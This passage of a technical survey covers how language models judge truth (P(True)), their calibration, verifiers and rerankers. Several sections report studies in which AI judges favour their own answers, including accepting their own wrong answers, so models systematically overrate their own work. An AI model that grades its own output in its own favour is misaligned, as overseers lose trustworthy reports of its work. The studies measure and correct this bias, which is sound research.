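The two scores also often give different top answers. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's trivia test, generation probability and P(True) favored the same one of ten candidates on only 592 of 1,000 questions. Saturation probably explains some of the 408 mismatches, since several candidates for the same question could score close to 1 and tiny differences would decide which came first. Even so, the top answer changes too often for a researcher to treat the scores as interchangeable.

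### Truth judgments against likelihood as a warning of errors

Scoring the options of a multiple-choice question already gives their probabilities, whereas P(True) requires an extra query. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) therefore tested whether the extra query predicts mistakes better than the option probabilities do. It used the difficult part of the ARC school science tests and multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, with five models of 1.1 to 8 billion parameters.

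The two baselines score each option by its log-likelihood after a prompt that lists the question and all the options. LL-SUM adds up the log-probabilities of the option's tokens, and LL-AVG divides this sum by the number of tokens. Softmax then converts the scores to probabilities, and the highest is taken as the model's confidence. The two baselines can pick different answers. If one option has two tokens with probability 0.5 each and another has four with probability 0.6 each, the options' probabilities are 0.25 and 0.13, so LL-SUM picks the first with a confidence of 0.66. LL-AVG compares 0.5 with 0.6 and picks the second with a confidence of 0.55.

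The model then judged the option that LL-AVG had picked, and the researcher computed P(True), renormalized over several spellings of both verdicts. The table shows the AUROC of each score under the study's default truth query.

| Questions | Model | LL-AVG | P(True) | LL-SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 |
| ARC | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 |
| ARC | Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 |
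| ARC | TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 |
| ARC | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| TruthfulQA | Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| TruthfulQA | Phi-2 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TruthfulQA | TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| TruthfulQA | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

P(True) won clearly on ARC for three models and lost to LL-SUM in every other case. On TruthfulQA it also lost to LL-AVG for three of the five models. Its score of 0.363 for TinyLlama there is worse than chance, so the model tended to give its wrong answers a higher P(True) than its right ones. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions behind TruthfulQA may choose the false answer and then judge it true. The paper offers a similar explanation but notes that the two datasets also differ in other ways.

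Even on ARC, P(True)'s advantage is less clear for a program that withholds doubtful answers. The usual measure for this is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate among the remaining answers as the program withholds more of them, so lower is better. For Phi-2, P(True) had the higher AUROC but the worse AURC, 0.275 against 0.233 for LL-SUM. This can happen because LL-SUM scores the answers it picked itself, which were probably right more often than LL-AVG's. With Qwen2.5 7B, P(True) had a lower error rate when the program kept only the most confident half of the answers (12.1% against 14.8%) but a higher one when it kept 80% (27.1% against 23.5%).

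DeepSeek's poor results may partly reflect the format, because it is a reasoning model and the study read its verdict from the first token after the prompt. The largest of these models is very small by 2026 standards, and all the tests were multiple-choice. Listing the options in the prompt helps the likelihood scores because less probability is split among different wordings of the same answer.

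### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers to one question differ in meaning. A program groups the samples that mean the same thing, takes the share $p_c$ of samples in each group *c*, and computes

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

which is 0 if every sample has the same meaning.

In the earlier example about the most populous nation in North America, the entropy of the four strings is 1.32. Grouping them by meaning gives shares of 0.60 and 0.40 and a semantic entropy of 0.67. The semantic entropy better describes how undecided the model is.

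Semantic entropy is a fairer comparison for P(True) than the probability of one string, but it gives a single number for the whole question, while P(True) can differ for each proposed answer. If a model is asked to name a noble gas and gives a different one in every sample, its semantic entropy is high although all its answers are right, and P(True) can be near 1 for each. If a model always gives the same wrong answer, its semantic entropy is 0, but a truth query might still expose the error. Semantic entropy is also 0 for a model that always gives its best guess, even if its credence in that guess is only 0.6.

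P(True) has the opposite weakness. A model that gives high scores to every plausible answer it is shown will still vary in its sampled answers when it hasn't learned the correct one. Semantic entropy takes more compute, though, since it requires many samples and a second model to group the ones that mean the same thing.

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* did not compare P(True) with semantic entropy. Evidence from a similar method, self-consistency (the share of samples that agree with the answer), suggests that semantic entropy would be a strong competitor. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's experiments, self-consistency was the strongest baseline overall, ahead of P(True) and of percentages that the models stated. But it can't simply replace truth judgments, because their combination of self-consistency with distractor-normalized judgments did better with 10 model calls than self-consistency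 alone did with 100.

### Does poor validation cause wrong answers?

Kalai and colleagues proved an inequality that seems to connect the two abilities directly. They argue that generating valid text is harder than judging whether text is valid, because a generator has to make that judgment implicitly for every candidate. Their theorem gives a lower bound on how often a base model generates errors, based on how often a classifier misjudges validity.

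The simplest version has no prompts. Every plausible string is either valid or an error, and *V* and *E* are the sets of each. The training text follows a distribution *p* that contains only valid strings, and the model has learned a distribution $\hat p$. The validity test draws half its strings from the training distribution and half uniformly at random from the errors. The classifier accepts a string *x* if $\hat p(x) > 1/|E|$. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate (the subscript abbreviates "is it valid") and $\mathrm{err}$ is the probability that the model generates an error, then

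$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = |\hat p(A) - p(A)|$$

where *A* is the set of strings that the classifier accepts.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The classifier makes two kinds of mistake, rejecting valid strings and accepting errors. Since the two halves of the test have equal weight, $2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} = \bigl(1 - p(A)\bigr) + |E \cap A|/|E|$.
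2. The model gives each error in *A* a probability above $1/|E|$, so it generates errors in *A* with a probability of at least $|E \cap A|/|E|$.
3. The model's total probability outside *A* is at least $1 - p(A) - \delta$. Valid strings there have at most $1/|E|$ each, so together they have at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest belongs to errors.

Adding the two amounts of probability on errors gives the inequality.

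Suppose the question is someone's birthday, so one date is right and 364 are wrong. A model that knows nothing gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects them all. It misclassifies every valid string but correctly rejects every error, so its error rate is ½. Since *A* is empty, δ is 0, and the bound is 1 − 1/364 ≈ 0.997. The model's actual probability of naming a wrong date is 364/365, also about 0.997.

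The first correction term, $|V|/|E|$, weakens the bound when there are many valid strings. Different wordings of a right answer count separately, so the term can grow in open-ended tasks. With prompts, it becomes the largest number of valid replies to any prompt divided by the smallest number of errors for any prompt. The second term, δ, measures miscalibration at a single threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the training loss as the probabilities above the threshold are rescaled, so ordinary next-token training tends to make it small. Post-training can make δ large, which makes the bound much weaker.

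The theorem's classifier compares a generation probability with a threshold and doesn't use the model's reply to a truth query. Suppose a model spreads its generation probability evenly over all 365 dates when asked for someone's birthday, but replies "True" only to the correct date. Its truth judgments are perfect, yet it generates a wrong birthday 99.7% of the time. The theorem allows this because the error rate of its classifier is still ½. It also allows a model that generates only right answers but replies "False" when asked whether each one is true.

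The inequality therefore doesn't imply that a model with better truth judgments will hallucinate less, or that a model that hallucinates must judge truth badly. The result would apply to truth judgments only if they agreed with thresholded generation probabilities, and the experiments show that they often don't. In the Volvo example, a model can generate "BMW" most of the time and still give a correct answer an equally high P(True).

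A separate theorem covers multiple-choice questions, where the first correction term is too large to be useful. With two options it equals 1, and the bound is empty. If each question has *C* options and exactly one is right, then

$$\mathrm{err} \ge 2\left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\mathrm{opt}(G)$$

where $\mathrm{opt}(G)$ is the lowest error rate that any model of the same family could achieve on the validity test with any threshold. This version has no calibration term. A truth query can count as a two-option question, with "True" and "False" as the options, so the theorem applies to it with *C* = 2. But it then limits how often the model generates the wrong verdict, and still says nothing about the answers the model gives to open questions.

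### Training the two to agree

Training can make the two signals agree more often. Li and colleagues did this without labeled data. They had Alpaca-30B generate answers and judge them, then fine-tuned it on only the cases in which its judgment agreed with its answer. Three rounds raised its consistency from 65% to 94%. (The starting figure is higher than the 60% in the earlier table because the model reasoned step by step on two tasks.) Fine-tuning on all the cases left consistency at 63%.

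Accuracy improved too, though less. In arithmetic, the share of right answers rose from 67% to 73% and the accuracy of the judgments from 74% to 83%. On trivia, the share of right answers rose by about one percentage point, no more than with unfiltered training. Li and colleagues suggest that filtering by agreement works because a case is more likely to be right if both signals support it. This depends on the signals having different weaknesses. In the smaller Alpaca-7B, consistency also rose but accuracy sometimes did not.

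RankAlign trains the truth judgments to follow the generation probabilities. It takes two question-answer pairs, and if the model is more likely to generate the first answer than the second, the training loss rewards a higher probability of "Yes" for the first. Averaged over all models and tasks, the correlation between truth judgments and generation probabilities rose by about 32 points on a scale of 100. For Gemma 2 2B, however, the training sometimes made the model much worse at ranking correct answers. The next table shows the mean reciprocal rank of correct answers, which is 1 if the right answer is always the model's most probable one and 0.5 if it is always second.

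| Task | Correlation before | Correlation after | Reciprocal rank before | Reciprocal rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categories | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Synonyms | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.18 | about 0 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.53 |
| Trivia | 0.19 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.10 |

The share of correct trivia answers that the model accepted also fell, from 64% to 40%. This damage isn't inevitable, since the Llama models in the study lost little accuracy on the last two tasks, but the training loss contains no information about what is true.

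The 2026 paper's method, FLORA, works in the opposite direction. It corrects the generation scores for frequency, trains them to follow the truth judgments, and adds ordinary training on labeled examples. Rodriguez and colleagues chose tasks on which the model judged better than it generated. FLORA's better variant had the highest AUROC for generation scores in four of six combinations of model and task, and tied for the highest in one. In the sixth, Python programs with Qwen3.5 9B, plain fine-tuning on the labeled examples reached 0.941 and FLORA reached 0.889. On both instruction-following tests, the weaker variant left the generator worse than before training.

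FLORA brought the scores into agreement without making the model's verdicts less accurate. Their accuracy stayed the same or rose, and on the programming task it rose by 14 to 17 percentage points. However, the evaluation ranked fixed sets of responses, and Rodriguez and colleagues do not show that the model's answers under greedy decoding improved.

When truth judgments and generation probabilities disagree, the one that is less accurate for the task should be adjusted to match the other. The RankAlign paper suggests that generation probabilities may be better calibrated in base models, because those models were trained to predict the next token. Gekhman and colleagues, however, found that truth judgments were better at ranking answers to obscure factual questions. Wang and Stengel-Eskin average the two signals, which avoids the choice and needs no training.

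## Do models favour their own answers when judging truth?

A model may give its own answer a high P(True) because the answer is good. It may also repeat a mistake when judging because the same gap in its knowledge affects both steps, which is a shared error. Or it may show favoritism, usually called self-preference, by scoring the text higher because the text is its own, for instance because the wording is what it would normally produce. All three produce the same high score, but only favoritism makes the score depend on who wrote the statement.

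### Judging answers from models of different sizes

Kadavath and colleagues had base models of several sizes judge answers sampled from one another. They suspected that a model would find its own answers hard to judge, either because those answers lie close to its boundary between right and wrong or because it is overconfident about them. Models of every size had a higher AUROC when judging answers from smaller models, and larger models were better judges.

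So the smallest model could sort its own answers more easily than the largest model's. If a model's own text were the main source of difficulty, the opposite should have happened. Small models probably make cruder mistakes, which are easier to spot. But the experiment doesn't rule out favoritism, because a constant bonus for a model's own text would raise the scores of its right and wrong answers equally and leave the AUROC on those answers unchanged.

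The truth query in these tests did not state who had written the answer, so any favouritism could only have come from the text itself.

### Comparing the judge with outside judges

Most research on favouritism has a model choose the better of two answers, one of which is its own. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng did this in 2024 with summaries of news articles. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) write in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that this work linked a model's ability to recognise its own text to its preference for that text, but that such early tests did not separate preference from quality. A model that writes the better summary 80% of the time should choose its own 80% of the time.

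Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, express the problem as a formula. If δ is the difference in quality between the judge's answer and its rival, and *b* is the judge's bias toward its own answer, the judge chooses its own with probability

$$P(\text{own}) = \sigma(\delta + b)$$

An unbiased judge whose answer is better by 0.5 and a biased judge (*b* = 0.5) whose answer is no better both choose their own answer 62% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore take the win rate a judge gives its own answers and subtract the win rate three outside models give the same answers. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, while the outside judges gave them 54.5%, so it slightly underrated itself, although 52.3% alone would suggest a slight bias in its own favour. The outside judges are also fallible, and agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

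Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, made a similar comparison with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Eight models answered 620 questions from practicing physicians, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written them. On average, a judge placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven judges placed the same answer. All eight models favoured their own answers. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the effect by about 0.09 positions.

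The difference can arise because a model makes the same error when answering and when judging. A model that is wrong about the dose of a drug will put the wrong dose in its answer and then rank that answer highly, while judges that know the right dose rank it lower. The quality of the answers can't explain the difference, because every judge ranked the same ones.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

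Roytburg and colleagues looked at questions that the judge had answered wrongly, or at least worse than a rival. Earlier tests had counted every vote for the judge's own answer on these questions as harmful self-preference. But a judge that couldn't solve the problem may also be unable to tell which answer is right, and if it guesses, it will choose its own answer half the time. The researchers therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and asked again. Let $v_{\text{own}}$ be the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over the rival's, and $v_{\text{other}}$ the probability that it votes for the substitute over the rival's. The effect of authorship on that question is $v_{\text{own}} - v_{\text{other}}$.

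They applied this control to four earlier studies, with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. The table gives some of the results in percent. The paper reports the first and last columns, and the middle one follows by subtraction.

| Judge and task | Votes for its own wrong answer | Votes for other models' wrong answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 65.4 | 42.1 | +23.3 |
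| Qwen2.5 72B, mathematics | 54.1 | 34.1 | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, following instructions | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, mathematics | 30.6 | 35.7 | −5.1 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2 | 67.0 | −17.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty and the rest to authorship. That is, judges voted for other models' wrong answers roughly nine-tenths as often as for their own. About half of the experiments still showed a statistically significant preference. In a rerun of the 2024 study on news summaries, GPT-4 chose its own inferior summaries less often than other models' inferior ones, but that result rests on only 59 examples and on quality labels from GPT-5.

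The control also helps explain a disagreement about how self-preference varies with model size. Chen and colleagues found the strongest self-preference in small models: Qwen2.5 0.5B scored 41.7 points, and the 14B version scored 2.1. Roytburg and colleagues reused their data and found that the 0.5B model voted for inferior answers equally often whether they were its own or another model's. It was apparently guessing, and a judge that guesses between its own poor answers and a much better model's will choose its own far too often. With the control, larger models tend to show stronger self-preference.

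The remaining difference could still arise because the judge repeats its own mistake when judging, while the other model made a different one. Roytburg and colleagues therefore also swapped in only wrong responses that gave the same final answer as the judge's. Averaged over mathematics, programming and exam questions, 8 of 11 judges then showed no preference for their own response. The exceptions were Llama 3.3 70B (13 points), Qwen2.5 32B (12 points) and Qwen2.5 72B (8 points). Belief in the final answer can't explain these three preferences, so the cause must lie in the explanation or the wording.

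All these results come from choices between answers. A model that gives both answers a low probability of being true usually still has to pick one, whereas in a truth query it can judge both false. Its score for its own answer also depends on the answer it is compared with. The sizes of these effects therefore shouldn't be applied to P(True).

### True-or-false verdicts on a model's own errors

*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how models judge single answers. Six open-weight models that accept images answered questions about medical images from five datasets. Each model then saw the image, the question and its own answer in a fresh prompt and judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers as correct.

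A model that accepts any claim would do the same, so the researchers had every model judge the wrong answers of all six, without saying which model wrote each one. They then fitted a statistical model that allows for lenient judges and for wrong answers that judges in general tend to accept. The odds that a judge accepted a wrong answer were still 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. For a judge that accepts 60% of other models' wrong answers, this means accepting 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end. The comparison covered only wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether judges favour their own right answers.

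Another experiment suggests that much of this is shared error. The models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier answers, so they had no text to favor. In 79.0% of the cases where the first answer was wrong, the second was the same or compatible with it. Some of these matches could be coincidence, because two wrong answers to a yes/no question always agree.

Solving the question again is therefore a poor check. When Jin and colleagues used the second answer to verify the first, they accepted 83% to 95% of the wrong answers, depending on the dataset, compared with 68% to 76% for a plain verdict. They accepted only 32% to 45% when the model named a visual detail that would distinguish its answer from a rival answer, then examined the image for that detail without being shown either answer. This procedure also raised balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on right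 and wrong answers, on four of the five datasets. All six models were fairly small, and medical images are an unusually hard test.

### Separating shared error from favoritism

Suppose two judges have each answered that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Each then judges the truth of three false statements, with these invented values of P(True):

| Statement | Written by | P(True), judge 1 | P(True), judge 2 |
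|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's capital is Sydney. | the judge itself | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia. | another model | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Melbourne is the capital of Australia. | another model | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Comparing only the first and last rows, as a test of own errors against other models' errors would, makes the judges look identical. In both cases the difference in log-odds is 2.23, an odds ratio of about 9.3. The middle row splits this difference into two parts:

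$$\underbrace{\ell_{\text{own, Sydney}} - \ell_{\text{other, Sydney}}}_{\text{favoritism}} \;+\; \underbrace{\ell_{\text{other, Sydney}} - \ell_{\text{other, Melbourne}}}_{\text{shared error}}$$

For judge 1, favoritism accounts for 0.54 and shared error for 1.69. Judge 1 rates the claim that Sydney is the capital as true, whoever wrote it. For judge 2, favoritism accounts for 2.01 and shared error for 0.23. Judge 2 rates the claim as doubtful unless it wrote the sentence itself.

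A real test would need many questions, because P(True) also changes with wording for reasons unrelated to authorship. Having other models judge the same sentences would also help. If they also score the first sentence higher than the second, it is simply more convincing.

### Disguising the author

If favoritism depends on style, changing the style should reduce it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2026) tested this with five models on multiple-choice questions about long texts. Each model chose an option and explained its choice, then judged its own response against another model's. Mahbub and Feng focused on cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right. In those cases, judges that identified a response as their own were also more likely to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63.

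A separate model then replaced two words in each judge's response with synonyms. The judges recognized their own responses less often and chose the right answer more often. To check that the synonyms hadn't just made the responses worse, Mahbub and Feng showed the same altered responses to judges that hadn't written them, and those judges changed their choices much less.

Mahbub and Feng then had the judge paraphrase its rival's response, so that both responses were in the judge's style. The preference grew, though they had expected it to shrink further. They conclude that when style no longer distinguishes the responses, the judge picks the one it agrees with, which in these cases is its own mistake. They call this shared belief.

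They also swapped the explanations, so that the rival's right option came with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's wrong option came with one written by the rival. The three larger models became more likely to choose the right option. Their own text could therefore lead them to reject their own answer, which is good evidence of favoritism. The two smaller models became less accurate.

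### Showing the reasoning behind an answer

The reasoning behind an answer gives a judge more text in which to find a mistake, but it may also persuade the judge. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* gave ten judges, including Qwen3-8B, the same answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. Qwen3-8B had written all the answers. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, only 23.2% of the answers were right. The table shows the percentages of wrong and right answers that some of the judges accepted, calculated from the paper's figures.

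| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, with reasoning | Right answers accepted, answer only | Right answers accepted, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B (the author) | 50 | 86 | 84 | 96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 30 | 29 | 89 | 83 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 23 | 91 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 | 8 | 91 | 56 |

Without the reasoning, Llama 3.1 8B accepted more of Qwen3-8B's wrong answers than Qwen did. This is weak evidence against favoritism, because Llama may be more lenient in general. A fair test would also need Qwen's verdicts on Llama's answers.

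Qwen3-8B accepted far more wrong answers when it saw its own reasoning. Llama also accepted more, though it had not written the reasoning, so reasoning can mislead a judge without any favoritism. The judge may pick up the author's error from the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 used Qwen's reasoning to find mistakes, but they also rejected more right answers. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the reasoning, all the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers.

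Higher agreement with the answer key can hide a model's bias towards its own answers. On GSM8K, 94.0% of Qwen3-8B's answers were right. Showing it the reasoning raised the share of its verdicts that were correct from 75.2% to 94.6%, but it then accepted 99.0% of its answers. Accepting all of them would have made 94.0% of its verdicts correct.

To find out what persuades a judge, the researchers edited the reasoning. Nearly all judges rejected more answers when the researchers added true but irrelevant facts, which made the text less fluent. The effect was larger when the added facts were false.

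Asking the judge to reason before it votes has no consistent effect on its preference for its own answers. In Roytburg and colleagues' controlled comparison, reasoning first raised Qwen2.5 7B's preference for its own wrong answers from 9 to 19 points in mathematics but lowered it from 10 to −5 points on exam questions.

### Accepting corrections to its own draft

The tests so far mostly concealed who had written what. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) made authorship explicit and used instructions that a program can check, such as writing entirely in capital letters. Four models wrote drafts, and the researchers kept those that broke an instruction. For each, they found one edit that fixed the fault without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in the same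 conversation. A model from a different family judged the same edit in a new conversation, where the prompt presented the text only as a draft.

Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of these correct edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so the writing models showed no detectable reluctance to accept corrections. Guey and Bougault say that they can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. The comparison also depends on how strict the other models were. Rejection rates ranged from 13.7% to 17.5% for the writing models, but from 8.8% to 43.6% for the models they were compared with.

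This result doesn't contradict the evidence that larger models favour their own answers. The four models were mid-sized, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, and the faults were easy to see once an edit had pointed them out. Shared errors therefore had little chance to affect the judgments. A model that holds a false belief about a fact has no such edit to look at.

### Effects on P(True) as a credence

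A shared error makes P(True) less accurate, but it doesn't make it a worse measure of what the model believes. A model that has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia should give that claim a high P(True), whoever wrote it. Shared errors worsen calibration and lower AUROC because some of the model's wrong answers score as high as its right ones. Rescaling the scores can't separate these answers. Separating them requires information the first judgment didn't use, such as a closer look at the image in Jin and colleagues' experiments.

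Favouritism makes P(True) a worse measure of credence, since the same claim gets different values depending on who wrote it. Authorship can be legitimate evidence, because a statement from a reliable source deserves more credence than one from an unreliable source. But a model's own answer usually comes from the same knowledge that it uses to judge the answer, so a bonus for authorship counts that knowledge twice. Suppose the model's knowledge justifies odds of 1.5 for a claim, a credence of 0.60. If it treats its earlier answer as independent evidence of the same strength, the odds become 2.25 and the credence rises to 0.69. Some extra trust is reasonable when the model reached its answer by long reasoning that the truth query doesn't show, because the answer then carries information that the model lacks when judging it.

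If favoritism adds a constant to the log-odds, a researcher who tests only the model's own answers can correct it like a label bias. When a test mixes the model's answers with other people's claims, the constant also changes the ranking, and the researcher should subtract it only from the log-odds of the model's own answers. In the two-judge example, this correction lowers judge 2's P(True) for its own sentence about Sydney from 0.80 to 0.35, but lowers judge 1's only from 0.80 to 0.70, since judge 1 does believe that Sydney is the capital.

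## Can truth judgments select and reward answers?

A model that solves a problem on one attempt in five will almost certainly solve it at least once in 32 attempts. Best-of-N selection is meant to exploit this by sampling N answers, putting each into a truth query, and submitting the one with the highest probability of "Yes". The model that judges the answers is called the verifier, and it may be the same model that wrote them or a different one.

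### Choosing among four answers

Suppose a model is asked how many pens Maria has left after she buys four packs of six and gives six pens away. The right answer is 18. The model writes four worked solutions, and a verifier gives each one a probability of "Yes" (the numbers are invented). The last two columns show these scores after two kinds of distortion.

| Solution's answer | P(Yes) | Log-odds divided by 2.5 | Log-odds lowered by 1 |
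|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 24 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| 24 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 30 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.08 |

Best-of-N submits 18 in every column. Rescaling all the scores with a strictly increasing function *g* can't change which is highest, because $g(s_1) > g(s_2)$ exactly when $s_1 > s_2$. A verifier can therefore be badly calibrated, or biased toward "No", and still select good answers.

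Calibration does matter when a program has to decide whether to answer. With a cutoff of 0.8, the program submits the answer 18 in the first column and withholds it in the other two. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives a real example, in which a software agent made one attempt at each programming issue and a verifier filtered the attempts by P(yes). A cutoff of 0.5 lowered the share of solved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct fixes and the agent had no other attempt to submit.

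Calibration also matters when comparing answers to different questions. If the verifier is biased toward "No" only on arithmetic, 18 still scores highest for the pens question, but its score drops from 0.90 to 0.77. It then ranks below an answer to a history question that scores 0.85.

Weighted majority voting also depends on the actual values of the scores, because it adds them up across all solutions that reach the same answer. In the first column, the answer 24 wins by 1.10 to 0.90, but in the last column, 18 wins by 0.77 to 0.66.

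### Verifiers trained to judge

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced GSM8K and used it to train verifiers. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labeled each by whether its final answer was right, and trained a second model to predict the label from the logit of one token reserved for the purpose. Using this verifier to pick the best of 100 solutions from a model with 6 billion parameters gave slightly better results than taking a single answer from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters.

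In training, a solution counted as correct if it reached the right number, even by faulty reasoning. The score therefore estimates the chance that the final answer is right, which can be higher than the chance that the whole solution is sound.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, trained the verifier to reply to a truth query in ordinary words. Let *x* be a problem, $y^+$ a right solution, $y^-$ a wrong one, and *I* the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?". The training loss is

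$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y^+, I)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log p(\text{No} \mid x, y^-, I)\bigr] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{solve}}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{solve}}$ is the usual next-token loss on correct solutions, so the verifier also practices solving problems, and λ sets its weight. The score of a new solution is the probability of "Yes".

This loss is lowest when P(Yes) equals the share of right solutions among similar training examples, so the score is designed to be a probability. But half the training solutions were right, while the model that wrote the GSM8K test solutions was right 73% of the time. If the two sets were otherwise alike, a score of 0.5 would correspond to a 73% chance of being right.

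In a second version, the verifier writes out a check of the solution before it replies. Its verdict depends on the check, so Zhang and colleagues sampled *K* = 32 checks $v_i$ and averaged the probabilities:

$$r(x, y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} p(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, v_i, I)$$

They call this majority voting, although it averages probabilities instead of counting verdicts. The average estimates the sum over all possible chains of reasoning, which a single reply can't provide.

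One GSM8K solution overlooked the word "each" in the price of two subscriptions. A verifier trained as an ordinary classifier scored it 0.999, while the averaged score was 0.0015. Selecting solutions by averaged score raised accuracy from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K and from 28% to 44.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, although the verifier had trained only on grade-school problems. Ordinary classifiers can provide much of this gain. On the high-school mathematics questions in MMLU, selecting with the classifier raised accuracy from 52.2% to 74.8%, compared with 76.1% for averaged scores. Without written checks, the Yes/No verifier was about as good as the classifier or slightly better.

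Training a verifier can also save computation. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) compared Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned as a verifier with the same model given only a verification prompt and two examples. The fine-tuned verifier reached similar accuracy on MATH with as little as one-sixteenth of the computation.

### Yes/no scores in current systems

Search systems use the same readout in rerankers, which improve the order of the documents that a faster search has found. *Qwen3 Embedding* (2025) introduced three rerankers with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. According to *BioELX* (2026), they are trained to answer "yes" or "no" to whether a document is relevant to a query, and their score is the renormalized probability of "yes".

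*MIPR* (2026) describes a shortcut for computing the score. The score depends only on the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits, and each logit is the dot product of its token's vector, $w$, and the model's final internal state, $h$. The score is therefore $\sigma\bigl((w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}})^{\mathsf T} h\bigr)$, so a program can store $w_{\text{yes}} - w_{\text{no}}$ and skip the rest of the vocabulary.

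Fine-tuning helps small rerankers most. In *System One models Are Not Better Rerankers* (2026), it raised the average score over ten search tests from 26.6 to 56.1 for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from 51.1 to 59.4 for the 8-billion one. *When Should Queries Be Decomposed?* (2026) got better rankings from yes/no probabilities than from asking a model for a grade from 0 to 10. However, it also switched from a general model to the fine-tuned rerankers, which may explain part of the improvement. A reranker's score also measures relevance, and a relevant document can be false.

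Verifiers for other tasks use verdict probabilities mainly to avoid ties, because a verifier that replies only "yes" or "no" gives every accepted candidate the same score. *Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* (2026) selected among generated images using the probability of the verdict instead of the verdict alone. This raised the score on GenEval, a test of whether images match their descriptions, from 74.7 to 80.5.

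*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced the two verdicts with a 20-level scale. Its verifier compares two attempts at a task and scores each by the average level, weighted by the probability of each level's token. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, a judge that used only its most probable grade gave both attempts the same grade in 26.7% of comparisons, while the weighted average produced no ties.

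Avoiding ties doesn't guarantee better choices. Kwok and colleagues had a judge score one pair of attempts 100 times on a five-level scale. The judge scored the right attempt higher 12 times and tied the two 88 times, so random tie-breaking would have picked the right one about 56 times. The weighted average was higher for the right attempt 69 times and for the wrong one 31 times. With 20 levels, it was higher for the right attempt 77 times and for the wrong one 23 times.

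The full method raised GPT-5.5's success rate on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5% by choosing among five attempts. Choosing a successful attempt whenever there was one would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the method chose among one attempt from each of three models and solved 78.2%. The three models averaged 76.1%, but the best solved 76.8%.

Ties are a particular problem for P(True) because its values bunch near 1, as the trivia experiments showed. In a sample of judgments by two models, *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) found that the median probability of the losing verdict was 10<sup>−10</sup>. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds 1 − 10<sup>−10</sup> to exactly 1, so many candidates with different log-odds tie.

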